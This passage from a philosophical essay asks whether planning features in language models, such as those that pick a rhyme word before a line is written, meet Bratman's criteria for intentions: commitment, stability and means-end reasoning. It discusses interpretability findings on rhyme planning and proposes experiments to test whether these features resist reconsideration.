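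This doesn't make the feature *only* a forecast while the model is writing, since the same state can also guide what the model writes. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, allows for states that carry information about the world and also shape what a system does. But for such a state to count as a directive representation, Ward requires that it help bring about an outcome in a way that doesn't depend on any particular behavior, so that the system can reach the same outcome under different conditions. A nerve cell in the spine that makes a muscle contract doesn't meet this requirement. It reliably brings about one specific behavior, so it is a mere trigger and does not represent the command "contract."

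The injected "green" features pass this test where the model wrote a line that led to "green" in a way that suited the poem, as in the line about a verdant meadow. They are closer to a trigger where the model seems merely to have put "green" at the end, as in the line about a bot. Backward planning therefore matters even for the modest claim that a feature represents something to be done.

### What training selected the features for

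Many philosophers reserve the term "proper function" for effects that explain why a thing exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its proper function, because it helped animals' ancestors survive and so explains why animals have hearts. The "rabbit" features clearly steer a line, but whether steering is their proper function depends on why training produced them.

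In basic training, a network predicts the next token of text that people have already written. It writes nothing itself, so no feature can persist because of how it steered the network's own writing. The "rabbit" features would have persisted because they improved predictions of other people's rhymes, and their power to steer would be a side effect. Williams raises this possibility but notes that some training procedures involve generating text. Developers commonly train chatbots further by scoring the responses they write, which could reinforce a feature because of the text it leads to.

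*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by Coelho Mollo and Millière, makes a similar argument about how models represent the world. When further training rewards accurate answers, internal states that help to produce true answers persist because they carry information about the world. The paper argues more tentatively that prediction alone can sometimes have this effect. For example, a model that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game may come to track the state of the board. But tracking the board is a descriptive function, and a model that only ever predicts could acquire it and still have no proper function of directing anything.

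Williams therefore expects some models to have directive proper functions and others to have states that merely play a directive role. Maar and colleagues found that models planned more after being trained to follow instructions, which loosely fits this expectation but does not show that the training rewarded rhymes.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that a part of an AI system has a function if it contributes to what people design, deploy or use the system to do, regardless of its training history. For example, minerals in Roman concrete formed tiny plates that resisted fracture in seawater. The Romans did not know this, but the minerals still had that function because it helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted. Similarly, the "rabbit" features would have the function of steering a line whenever people use the model to write verse, and would malfunction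 if they failed to do so. If a publisher used the same model only to rate submitted poems, the features would lose that function.

This account deals well with the difference between reading and writing, but it makes the features' function depend on the users' purposes. Bratman's tests concern what a state does in an agent's own reasoning, so its causal role is enough for applying them. Judged by their causal role, the features have the right direction of fit while the model writes. Desires have the same direction of fit, so this doesn't settle whether the features resemble intentions or only desires.

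### Williams's five properties

Williams's preprint *Intention-like Representations in Language Models?* addresses that question by comparing two kinds of representation with five properties philosophers have associated with intentions.

One of Williams's two candidates is the function vector, which Eric Todd and colleagues identified by giving models short lists of examples. If the prompt is "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up," a capable model continues with "down." The researchers extracted a pattern of activity that seemed to represent the task of giving an opposite. When they inserted this pattern into the model as it processed the single word "common," the model answered "rare." Williams's other candidate is the output feature, which promotes a particular output instead of responding to something in the input, and his main example is the "rabbit" features.

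| Property | Example in a person | Williams's assessment of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | Intending to put beer in the fridge | Some evidence, depending on what "function" means |
| Distality (how far ahead it reaches) | Snapping one's fingers now, or retiring in one's sixties | Fairly strong, though the upper limit is unclear |
| Abstraction (how much it leaves open) | Exact dance steps, or getting a well-paid job | Fairly strong, with the same doubt about limits |
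| Commitment | Deciding to eat the cake despite wanting to lose weight | Weakest |
| Planning | Buying tickets because of a planned holiday | Fairly strong, mainly for output features |

According to the preprint's abstract, on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, the representations are like intentions in many respects but differ in important ways. Williams suspects that they may be borderline cases, with no clear answer to whether they are intentions. He also co-wrote *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, whose abstract on the same page is more favorable. It concludes that three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for making art may all arise in at least some generative models.

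The mixed result looks worse for the models by Bratman's standards than on Williams's list. Distality and abstraction are not among the five tests, since desires and forecasts can also reach far ahead and leave much open. Settling, stability and consistency are among them, and all three fall under what Williams calls commitment, where he finds the models weakest.

### Rival rhymes

Williams's argument about commitment, as he gives it on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, can be set out as follows:

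1. At the line break, features for several rival rhyme words are active together.
2. Each of these features influences the words that the model goes on to write.
3. The network's final output is a probability distribution, and sampling decides between the words that remain possible.
4. An intention settles on one option from a set of incompatible ones.
5. The features therefore bias the model towards certain endings without committing it to any of them.

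The carrot couplet provides good evidence of rival features, since both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. It is less clear that both shaped the line. The model switched to "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit," but the "habit" features may have had no effect until then. A more direct test would be to suppress "habit" alone and see whether the probabilities of the middle words change.

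Sampling also complicates the argument. Williams's example, in which the model writes "rabbit" in seven of ten runs, is hypothetical. Lindsey and colleagues used greedy decoding for the couplet, so the same prompt would lead to "rabbit" every time. When a program does sample at random, it draws one token at a time, and each token changes the odds for the rest of the line, so it never draws directly from a list of rhymes fixed at the line break.

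Williams accepts that researchers may yet find another representation that selects one of the rival options. But he suspects the problem is more fundamental, because these networks always have many features active at once, and leaning towards an outcome may be good enough for their tasks.

### Two targets that cannot both be hit

Bratman's theory allows for states that guide action without settling anything. He introduced his example of such a state to refute what he calls the Simple View, the claim that anyone who does something intentionally must have intended to do it.

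A player guides one missile towards target 1 with one hand and another towards target 2 with the other. Both shots are difficult, and there is a reward for hitting either target. The player knows that the two games are linked, so that if both targets are about to be hit, the machines shut down. Trying for both still makes sense because it raises the chance of hitting one. Suppose that the player hits target 1. Bratman reasons in four steps:

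- The player hit target 1 intentionally, having wanted to hit it, aimed at it and succeeded through skill.
- Intending to hit target 1 while also intending to hit target 2 would violate strong consistency, because the player knows that both cannot happen.
- Trying for both targets is perfectly reasonable, so the player is not being inconsistent and cannot have both intentions.
- The player's attitudes towards the two targets are alike, so the player has neither intention.

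A person can therefore aim at something, adjust to it and hit it intentionally without intending to hit it. In later work Bratman calls the states that guide such attempts *guiding desires*. The player does intend something, such as to try to hit each target, to hit each one if possible, or to hit one of the two.

Some philosophers reply that the player intends to hit both targets and is not irrational. Among their reasons, which Núñez (2020) collects in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, are that trying to do something already implies intending it, and that intending a goal is just having settled on pursuing it, as the player has with both targets. Núñez then formulates a weaker norm that these philosophers could accept, which is that one should not intend two things at once while believing that *intending* one of them would prevent the other. The player does not break this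 norm, because aiming at target 1 does not guarantee hitting it. The player can pursue both and "let the world decide," a phrase Núñez quotes from Bratman. If target 1 were so easy that deciding to hit it ensured success, intending to hit both would be self-defeating.

Rival rhyme features would meet the weaker norm, since even an injected word ended the line only 70 percent of the time. That helps with the consistency condition but does less to show that the network has settled on a word. Being settled on *pursuing* a goal doesn't give later reasoning a fixed outcome to work from. The player can't plan an evening around having hit target 1, in the way that the woman who has decided on the library can think about parking there.

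The "rabbit" and "habit" features seem to fit Bratman's account of guiding desires better than his account of intention. A line can have only one last word, but each feature favors a different one, and neither seems to have eliminated the other. However, the comparison with Bratman's video game fails in two ways.

Bratman can conclude that the player intends to hit *neither* target only because the player has no reason to favor one over the other. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare make this point with the question of which target the player would intend to hit, if only one. In the carrot couplet the answer is obvious, because "rabbit" was the stronger candidate. A player who concentrated on target 1 and kept a hand near the other controls in case something went wrong might well intend to hit target 1.

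The other concerns how the rivals guide action. In Bratman's example, each target separately guides one of the player's hands. He contrasts this with a shooter who has one gun and only enough skill to aim at a pair of targets that stand close together. This shooter intentionally hits one of the two, but does not intentionally hit target 1 in particular. A line of verse is at first more like the single gun. "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" and "His hunger was a powerful habit" share their first three words, which suit either ending equally well. The lines first differ at the fourth word, where the "rabbit" features promoted "like." If the model commits to "rabbit" at all before writing it, this is the earliest visible sign.

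Classifying the features as guiding desires also leaves open what the model intends. On Bratman's account, intentional action at least typically involves an intention to do something, even if it is only to hit one of two targets. For the model, the obvious counterpart is an intention to end the line with a rhyme. Features for the rhyming sound did come first and activated both candidates. Yet when "green," which doesn't rhyme, was injected, the model often ended the line with it. An agent who firmly intended to rhyme would have rejected that word. This is only weak evidence against an intention to rhyme, though, because an artificially strong feature might override a real commitment.

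Bratman's paper also suggests a better experiment. He argues that an intention to hit target 1 differs from a state that merely guides the attempt because the intention constrains the agent's other intentions. If the "rabbit" features work like an intention, strengthening them should weaken the "habit" features, and suppressing them should let the "habit" features grow. If they work like a guiding desire, the two sets of features should vary independently until something outside them selects one option. The switch from "rabbit" to "habit" fits both patterns, because in either case the network would produce the second-strongest option once the strongest was removed.

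### Deliberation and partial intentions

A defender of intentions in language models could reply that Williams has looked too early. People also consider several options before they decide. At breakfast, while the woman was choosing between the library and the museum, she was considering both but did not yet intend to visit either. The rival features at the line break might likewise be part of deliberation, before the network has decided.

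This is possible, but then one candidate should win at some later point, the others should fade, and the rest of the computation should proceed from the winner. Lindsey and colleagues did not find such a point. Injecting "green" changed the ending only when done at the line break, so if the model decides later in the line, their intervention did not reveal where. The model also starts writing before any such decision. A person who is still deliberating can usually wait, but the network must give probabilities for the next token on every pass. By the fourth word of the couplet, "rabbit" was already influencing what the model wrote. The video-game example also describes options that steer conduct while the choice between them is still open.

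The deliberation reply works better for Leela, the chess network. It outputs nothing until its last layer, so its earlier layers could compare moves without acting on any of them. Cruz's finding that it processes more than one line of play is consistent with this. But the network's final output is again a set of probabilities, and the move follows immediately. If the network did make a decision, there would be almost no time left for reasoning based on it.

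Richard Holton offers a different way to keep the word "intention" while several options stay open. He argues that people often have *partial intentions*, which are intentions to pursue one of several alternative means to the same end. (These differ from Bratman's partial plans, which leave details blank.) Suppose the woman's car won't start, so she asks a neighbor for a ride, looks up the bus and pumps up her bicycle tires. She has settled on getting to the library. She does more than want each way of getting there, because she has taken steps towards all three, though she expects to drop two.

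On this view, the rhyme would be the model's end, and "rabbit" and "habit" would be partially intended means. The proposal fits the couplet better than a full intention to write "rabbit" does, and it explains why the two options do not have to exclude each other. But it also requires a state that has settled on the rhyme, and the evidence for one is mixed. Showing that each feature has some influence would not be enough, because guiding desires have influence too. Partial intentions would have to play some of the other roles of intentions, such as prompting a search for means.

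*Contrastive Intentions* defends the related view that intending is always relative to a set of alternatives, mainly to explain cases in which someone foresees a side effect without seeming to intend it. In such cases it can sound wrong to say that a person intends something, yet acceptable to say that she intends it *rather than* something else. By extension, a model might be settled on "rabbit" rather than "carrot," which would not rhyme, but still unsettled between "rabbit" and "habit." It would then be more informative to ask how many alternatives the model has ruled out than whether it has settled. In Bratman's own example of the flight home, the traveler has likewise ruled out the limousine but not yet chosen between the cab and the bus.

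### Temperature and the sampled word

If chance is what prevents the model from committing itself, removing chance should help. Most programs that run language models have a setting called temperature, written *T*, which controls how random the sampling is. If the network gives token *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, the program samples it with probability

*p*ᵢ(*T*) = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*).

Suppose the network gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.7 and "habit" 0.3. At a temperature of 1, the program writes "rabbit" 70 percent of the time. At 0.5 this rises to about 84 percent, and at 0.2 to about 99 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, the procedure becomes greedy decoding, and the program always writes "rabbit". Another common method, top-*p* sampling, keeps only the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, it would discard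 "habit" before drawing.

For the same text, though, the network computes the same 0.7 and 0.3 under all of these settings. Lowering the temperature makes the sampling program choose the more probable option more reliably, but it doesn't change how far the network leans towards that option. Greedy decoding would choose the more probable option every time even if the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49. So low temperature is a poor reply to Williams, unless the agent in question includes the sampling program as well as the network.

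But the same reasoning weakens his appeal to sampling. If the temperature doesn't affect whether the network has settled, neither does the random draw at the end. A man who has decided to press the left button may press the right one because his hand shakes, but he still intended to press the left. A network that gave "rabbit" a 99 percent probability and produced "habit" on an unlucky draw might be in a similar position. The continued activity of rival options inside the network is what counts against commitment, and it would do so even if the program never sampled at random.

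Perhaps sampling the word settles the choice. *Intention Collapse* (2026) uses "intention" for a model's internal state before it "collapses" into a specific output. It predicts that probes on that state should recover facts and lines of reasoning that never reach the final answer, and that extra reasoning steps should make the internal activity more varied even when the final answers converge. A state that still contains so many possibilities would be an odd thing to call an intention in Bratman's sense, because the model settles on an option only when it produces the output. Once it has written "rabbit," the act is over and there is nothing left to intend.

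Earlier words in the line are a better candidate for what settles the network on one word. After "His hunger was like a starving," few words other than the name of an animal would fit, and only "rabbit" would also rhyme. The network may then give "rabbit" nearly all of the probability, so the choice is effectively made. But the same text would narrow the options in the same way if a person had typed it, so the narrowing doesn't show that the network had already decided on "rabbit."

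In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that sampling cannot amount to a decision under any setting, including greedy decoding. He says randomness makes an output unpredictable without making anyone its author. His main concern is moral responsibility, which he holds requires the ability to undertake commitments. He thinks this ability depends on having states that mean something to the agent itself and a capacity to regard its actions as its own, and that language models have neither.

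Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice, but a choice can still involve one. Someone who cannot decide between the library and the museum may toss a coin and then plan her afternoon around the result. She made a decision when she accepted the result and began to reason from it. Later passes do something similar when they turn a sampled "like" into a full comparison, although they build on a word already in the text, not on a decision about a later word.

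He also says that models learn by predicting the next token of existing text and that sampling happens only once they are in use. This leaves out the further training in which chatbots are scored on responses they sample, which is the stage at which features could acquire the function of directing text.

Keshet and Williams both deny that models commit themselves, but different evidence would change their minds. Williams's objection concerns causal roles, and it would lose much of its force if researchers found a representation that reliably suppressed competing ones several words before the end of a line and served as the starting point for the words in between. Keshet rejects the functionalist view that a state with the right causal role *is* the corresponding mental state, because having that role would not show that the state meant anything to the model. Bratman's tests, read as dispositions,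 require only the causal role.

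## Stability over time and resistance to reconsideration

Bratman thinks an agent may reasonably act on an earlier decision even if comparing the options again would have led her to change it. In his example, a woman decides to see a play instead of going to a piano concert, then finds at the theater that the tickets cost more than she expected. She can still afford one, and she could either compare the two evenings again or just buy the ticket.

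Bratman is interested in the stability an intention shows when the agent's reasons have shifted and she carries on anyway. This goes further than saying that people often stick to their plans. If the woman thinks again about the price and still prefers the play, her plan survives only because her reasons for it do. Donald Davidson seems to have thought that intentions have no other kind of stability. He compared an intention to an interim report on what the agent thinks best, which she has no general reason to follow once her view turns out to be wrong. Bratman's standard is demanding for a language model. A network that works out the best rhyme afresh at every word, and gets the same answer each time because nothing has changed, would not meet it.

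### When it is reasonable not to reconsider

The higher ticket price neither makes the plan impossible nor supports it, and Bratman calls such news a *prima facie trigger* of reconsideration. Whether the woman should respond to it depends on what would happen if she did:

- She would stay with the play.
- She would switch to the concert, but the improvement would not be worth the cost of reconsidering.
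- She would switch, and the improvement would be worth the cost.

Reconsidering is worthwhile only in the last case. It takes time, and it can also unsettle other plans that people have built around the decision. If the woman has arranged to meet a friend after the play, she has to work out whether the concert would end in time.

An agent usually can't stop to work out whether reconsidering a plan would help. Bratman allows that people sometimes deliberate about whether to reopen a question, but says that anyone who did this regularly would get "hopelessly tangled up." People mostly rely on unreflective habits, which lead them to notice some problems and pass over others. Bratman judges these habits by their expected long-term effect on whether the agent gets what she rationally wants. If a habit does well enough, the agent can reasonably leave a plan alone because of it, even when reconsidering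 would have helped. A habit of leaving plans alone also makes coordination easier, because people are more willing to arrange lunch with someone who rarely reopens such arrangements.

Bratman makes an exception when it is obvious to the agent that a change would be worth the trouble. Unless she has reason to distrust her judgment, she must then reconsider. Otherwise she would be following a habit for its own sake, much like the utilitarians whom the philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused of worshipping rules.

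Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows what the exception rules out. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes some sickness but no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon there is nothing to gain by drinking. Edward McClennen argued that one should drink anyway, because a policy of carrying out such plans wins the money. Bratman disagrees, because drinking would obviously be pointless by then.

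However, he suspects that McClennen's approach may suit the design of artificial agents. A designer can build in whatever habits work best in the long run, without justifying each action to the machine. Training a language model is closer to this kind of design than to a person's reflection on her own habits. If sticking with a rhyme generally led to text that training rewarded, training could produce that habit even though it made some poems worse.

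It is less clear whether networks would benefit from such a habit. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, stresses that checking whether to reconsider must take fewer resources than deliberating. If deliberating takes very few, a separate check may be redundant. A language model does the same amount of work for a token whether it reuses an earlier choice or makes a new one, so keeping the earlier choice saves no time. It might free some of the network's limited capacity for other work. Coordination gives a better reason for stability, because the words in the middle of a line have to suit the word at the end. A model that switched to a different final word after "His hunger was like a starving" would probably write a bad line.

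### Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals

Computer scientists have tried to state these ideas precisely enough to specify an artificial agent. The best-known attempt is by Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990). They build intention out of a *persistent goal*, one that the agent may drop only under stated conditions. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a slightly revised definition. Let *x* be an agent, *p* what she wants to bring about, and *q* her reason for wanting it. Read ◇ as "at some point in the future" and □ as "from now on." Then *x* has a persistent goal to achieve *p*, relative to *q*, if

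BEL(*x*, ¬*p*) ∧ GOAL(*x*, ◇*p*) ∧ UNTIL[BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, ¬*q*)] GOAL(*x*, ◇*p*).

An agent has a persistent goal that *p*, relative to a reason *q*, when she believes that *p* is not yet true, has the goal that it will be, and keeps this goal until she believes that she has achieved it, that it will never happen, or that *q* no longer holds. Someone who wants to reach the library to return a book can therefore give up the goal if a friend returns the book for her. Without *q*, she could give it up only if she believed it was achieved or impossible, and Levesque and colleagues call such an agent fanatically committed. An agent intends an action when she has a persistent goal of having done it while believing throughout that she was doing it.

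Cariani separates *reconsideration*, which reopens a question, from *revision*, which changes the plan. Unlike Bratman's account, the definition of a persistent goal restricts only when the agent may drop the goal, not when she may reconsider it. An agent could reconsider every minute whether to go to the library, decide each time to go, and still satisfy the definition, but she would lose most of the benefit of deciding in advance.

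The clause *q* can also be too permissive. If *q* is "nothing better has turned up," the woman at the theater may drop the play for any better option, and her goal is hardly more stable than Davidson's interim report. Levesque and colleagues admit in a footnote that it would be better to let agents change their priorities and drop a goal that conflicts with a higher-priority one.

Munindar Singh raised a different objection. Cohen and Levesque also assumed that nobody keeps a goal forever. Suppose an agent has a persistent goal, never comes to believe that it is impossible, and makes no mistakes about whether she has achieved it. She must drop the goal eventually, and can do so only once she has achieved it, so the theory implies that she will achieve it even if she does nothing. In *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) try to answer the objection by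 adding the assumption that agents do not put off acting indefinitely. The objection shows that persistence establishes little by itself, because its definition covers how long a goal lasts but not what the goal does in the meantime.

Still, the definition suggests simple checks for a network. If the "rabbit" features work like a persistent goal, they should stop promoting the word once the model has written it, or if the prompt rules it out or says that the poem no longer needs to rhyme. A network that passed these checks would behave as though it had a persistent goal, but it might still be choosing its rhyme from scratch at every word.

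### Whether one pass is too short

The simplest argument against intentions within one forward pass is that nothing in a pass lasts long enough to be stable:

1. An intention resists reconsideration when the agent learns something new.
2. A pass receives all its input at the start, so nothing new can reach it before it ends.
3. A state confined to one pass therefore never has the chance to resist reconsideration.
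4. So no state confined to one pass is an intention.

The obvious reply is that Bratman describes stability as a disposition, and things can have dispositions they never show. If a glassblower melts down a vase a minute after finishing it, the vase was fragile for that minute even though nothing struck it. Likewise, if the woman decides to go to the library and faints a second later, she still intended to go. It is enough that her intention *would* have resisted reconsideration, so the conclusion does not follow from step 3.

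But the reply needs an explanation of what gives the state its disposition. The woman's disposition comes from her habits of reconsideration, which existed before she made this decision. Because of those habits, we can say what she would have done if she had stayed conscious and her friend had proposed tennis. A network's nearest equivalent is its parameters, which stay the same from one pass to the next. They might be set so that the network does not reconsider an earlier choice when there is only a weak reason against it.

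This could make a brief state stable if later passes would normally have used it, but it doesn't help a state that is confined to its pass. Fainting interrupted something that would otherwise have continued. Later passes do not draw on a confined state even when everything works normally, so nothing has been interrupted. For the state to last longer, the network would need different parameters, and so different habits. The behavior of that altered network is poor evidence about the dispositions of this one.

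A defender could look for resistance between layers instead. Attention brings in information from other positions at every layer, so a choice made at layer 20 might have to withstand contrary information that arrives at layer 30. Bratman's account doesn't rule out so short a timescale. The chess evidence is discouraging, though, because in the puzzles that Leela failed, later layers overturned the winning move without receiving new information about the board. Either the network had not yet settled on a move, or it dropped its choice without a reason.

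An intention resists reconsideration, but it also has to be open to change in the right circumstances. A tram keeps to its route whatever happens on the road, but it has not settled on the route in Bratman's sense, because nothing could lead it to take another.

### What the cache preserves

The brevity of a forward pass is not a problem if a state leaves traces in the cache. The cache entries from the end of a poem's first line stay available and unchanged while the model writes the second, so in that respect they are more durable than human intentions.

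The stored state lasts, but not in the way an intention does. Suppose a model represents "rabbit" at the line break but changes course halfway through the line and writes "habit." The stored "rabbit" state remains unchanged. If that state were an intention by itself, the model would still intend to write "rabbit" after giving it up. Similarly, a diary entry in ink stays on the page even if its author changes her plans, and it affects what she does only if she reads it and treats the matter as settled. If anything here has the stability of an intention, it must be the stored state together with the way later passes use it.

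Three things could be happening when a model ends a line with the rhyme that it represented at the start:

- *Recomputation:* later passes ignore the early choice and work out the rhyme again from the text.
- *Persistence:* later passes use the early choice, but only as one consideration among others.
- *Resistance:* later passes use the early choice and give little weight to minor reasons against it.

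Bratman has only resistance in mind. Ma and Rui's experiments help to separate recomputation from the other two because they show which positions supply the rhyme. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear." Each prompt included the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that." They copied the hidden state at one position from the "fear" prompt into the "fright" prompt and checked whether the model then finished the line with a rhyme for "fear." In the strongest version, they replaced the states in every layer at once. The table gives the percentage of completions with the new rhyme for four of their models.

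| Model (parameters) | Rhyming word replaced | Line break replaced | Word after the line break replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 85 | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen-3 (32 billion) | 76 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 75 | 2 | 0 |

In three of these models, later passes take the rhyme from the word "fright" itself. This looks like recomputation, because those passes use the model's reason for choosing certain endings instead of relying on an earlier choice. A model could produce the same rhyme this way without having settled on an ending in advance.

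When Ma and Rui replaced one layer at a time in the larger Gemma model, the rhyming word lost most of its influence around layer 30 of 62, just as the line break gained influence. The effect at the line break peaked at 63 percent. They traced the transfer to five attention components that carry information from the rhyming word to the line break. Replacing only that information produced the new rhyme in 57 percent of completions, nearly as many as when they replaced the whole state. This transfer happens between layers while the network processes the prompt, so it is not a case of a plan changing over time.

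The Gemma result is the best evidence in an open-weight model that a network stores something at the line break and uses it later. However, the experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 percent. Ma and Rui counted any ending that rhymed with the new word, so the stored state may specify only the sound and leave the choice between "appear" and "near" until later. That would not count against treating the state as an intention, since Bratman's plans are usually partial. But the experiment shows only that later passes use the state, which they could do whether it resists reconsideration or merely persists.

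The zeros in the last column show that changing the network's state after the line break did not change the rhyme. Similarly, injecting "green" in Claude worked only at the line break. These interventions probably failed because later passes do not read the rhyme from the other positions, in which case the failures are not evidence of resistance. Someone who keeps to her plan because she never received a warning has not resisted the warning. To test for resistance, researchers need to present a reason that the network does take into account.

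### Plans that shift as a model writes

Another study suggests that early plans are often not stable at all. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, propose that a model's plan moves as its own text accumulates. They describe planning as Bayesian inference, in which a model weighs possible responses *s* in light of the text so far, *I*:

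*P*(*s* | *I*) ∝ *P*(*I* | *s*) × *P*(*s*).

The last term is a general expectation acquired in training. The term before it measures how well a response fits the text. Yan and colleagues argue that prompts written by people differ slightly from what a model would write, which makes the model less certain how to respond. The model therefore relies on its general expectation at first. As it adds its own text, the uncertainty falls, and the plan shifts towards what the person requested and then settles.

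Researchers asked two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to guess the heights of randomly chosen British adults, 60 guesses in a row. They used regressions to predict later guesses from the models' internal states. Predictions got much worse with distance, as one would expect if early plans do not last. But predictions eight tokens ahead improved as the list grew, with the share of variance explained (*R*²) eventually approaching 0.8 for the Llama model and 1.0 for the Qwen model.

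In a second experiment, the models saw 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and had to continue the series. Their first numbers tended to be too low, and they corrected this as they went on. For a curve centered on 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9. When Llama had only its own numbers to continue from, the average was 9.4. This supports the idea that a model handles its own text better. For curves centered on 30 and −30, however, Llama's first number was further off when it continued from its own numbers, and for Qwen the difference was not statistically significant at any setting.

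If Yan and colleagues are right, early plans fail Bratman's stability condition. On their account, a model's plan changes simply because the model has started to carry it out. A person who has written half a line has usually learned nothing that bears on how it should end, so she has no reason to reconsider. The later convergence would not show stability either if the plan stops changing only because the text leaves fewer alternatives.

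However, the height experiment is a poor test of this. Yan and colleagues asked for independent random guesses, so a model that followed the instruction should not have settled on later guesses in advance. Greedy decoding also tends to make models repeat themselves, and one can predict later numbers in a repetitive list from earlier ones even if the model has no plan. They did not change the internal states to see whether the guesses changed, and they say ordinary prose still has to be tested. Their study gives a reason to check whether early representations last, but it doesn't show that a rhyme chosen at a line break drifts.

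### Giving a model a weak reason and a strong one

A better experiment would give a model a reason to change its rhyme after it had apparently chosen one. The larger Gemma model is a good candidate because later passes read its state at the line break. Suppose it has read "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and would normally end the next line with "night." After that line begins "and hoped that," the experimenters insert a note in brackets. A weak note says that the editor would slightly prefer the line to end with "light," and a strong one says that the editor will reject any other word there.

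They would also run each version with the early choice removed. They could do this by replacing the stored state at the line break with an average from many first lines that rhyme with "fright," which would keep the sound but remove any preference for "night." They would then need to reprocess the words after the line break, in case those words carried traces of the original choice.

If removing the early choice makes no difference, the model is recomputing the word from the text. It could be storing only the rhyme sound, so the researchers should repeat the experiment with two different rhyme sounds. If removing the choice makes a difference, the weak and strong notes can show whether the choice merely persists or also resists reconsideration.

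Take an invented example in which "night" and "light" are the only possible endings, and are equally likely once the early choice is removed. The early choice adds 2 to the log odds of "night." The weak note subtracts 1 and the strong note subtracts 5. The model would then write "night" with these probabilities:

| Note in mid-line | Early choice removed | Early choice merely persists | Early choice resists reconsideration |
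|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 88% | 88% |
| Weak | 27% | 73% | 88% |
| Strong | 1% | 5% | 1% |

With the early choice removed, the weak note makes "light" the more likely ending. In Bratman's terms, a fresh decision would have gone the other way. Yet "night" is still more likely in both of the other columns, and with greedy decoding the model would write it every time. Sticking to the original word is therefore not enough to show resistance, because an early preference that simply outweighs the note would have the same result.

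The two cases differ in how much the note changes the odds. If the early choice is just one more consideration, the weak note lowers the log odds by its full 1 whether or not the choice is present. If the model treats the question as settled, the weak note has little or no effect while the choice is present. The strong note should then reopen the question and remove the early choice's advantage entirely, so the last column falls to 1 percent instead of 5.

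Real results would be less tidy. The researchers would need to test notes of many different strengths, because a network can respond weakly to small changes for reasons unrelated to commitment. They should also include a note in favor of "night," which should not change the choice, and check that the model treats a bracketed note as an instruction rather than as part of the poem. Since rival rhymes stayed active together in Claude, the "merely persists" column seems more likely to describe current models, but the published experiments do not settle the question.

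### Networks that carry a plan between moves

Recurrent networks pass a hidden state from one move to the next and update it along the way, whereas Leela starts afresh with each position. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*) and Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues studied recurrent networks trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes back, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable.

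Both groups could read planned moves from the network's hidden state and change its behavior by altering that state. Bush and colleagues found that the network builds its plans in a way that resembles searching forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. It also solves more puzzles when given extra time before moving. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it sometimes gains time by pacing back and forth. The board stays the same during these delays, so to benefit from them the network must be building on its plan from earlier steps.

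Unlike a cached state, the plan can persist while the network improves it. But that means the network is still working on the plan, and Bratman's stability begins when an agent stops deliberating. Sokoban rarely tests whether the network would stop, because the board changes only when the player moves. Researchers could test this by altering the board during a game. A slightly shorter route would be a weak reason to change the plan, and a block on the planned route would be a decisive one, so a network with stable plans would often ignore the shortcut but look for a new route when blocked.

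## Finding means and filtering options

While an intention stands, it gives the agent the problem of how to carry it out and rules out options that conflict with it. Bratman and colleagues give the example of an agent who decides to read a certain book today. She now has to work out how to get the book, so she can concentrate on whether to borrow or buy it instead of surveying everything she might do with the day. Her decision also excludes options such as a long hike that would leave no time for reading.

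Bratman says that in both roles, intentions supply *framework reasons*, which determine what options are relevant and admissible before the agent weighs them. The intention does not act as an extra point in favor of reading. The "rabbit" features could steer a line of verse just by making some words more likely and others less likely. To play the roles Bratman describes, they would have to prompt a search for words that lead to "rabbit," or keep other words out of the comparison.

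### Serving a target and searching for a means

A network that writes suitable words on the way to a target might be doing any of the following:

- *Meeting a constraint:* after "there is 1," it writes "dog" and not "dogs," because of the text already on the page.
- *Serving a target:* it writes "is" because "1" is coming.
- *Searching for a means:* it registers that nothing yet leads to the target, comes up with candidates that would, and picks one.

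Means-end coherence often requires a search. If the woman who plans to drive to the library finds that her car is out of gas, she looks for another way to get there, though her plan didn't include one.

The couplet evidence shows a network producing words that lead to a target. In Claude, the "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which promoted "like." But training may have built in that route from the target to the earlier word. Similarly, a commuter who turns left at the bank every morning does so because it leads to his office, but he isn't working out how to get there. Closing the road would test whether he can, and the equivalent test for the network is to block its usual route and see whether it reaches the target another way.

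Researchers could try the same with the carrot couplet by forbidding "like" and checking whether the model still prepares for "rabbit," perhaps with "His hunger was as wild as a rabbit." If it did, that would still be weak evidence of a search. A forward pass gives every token a probability, so the program would pick the next most probable token, which the "rabbit" features might already have been promoting. Features for a new route that became active only after the block would be stronger evidence. The Sokoban networks, which solve more puzzles when they have extra time to build their plans, come closer to searching than any language model in the couplet experiments.

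### Failing to take the means

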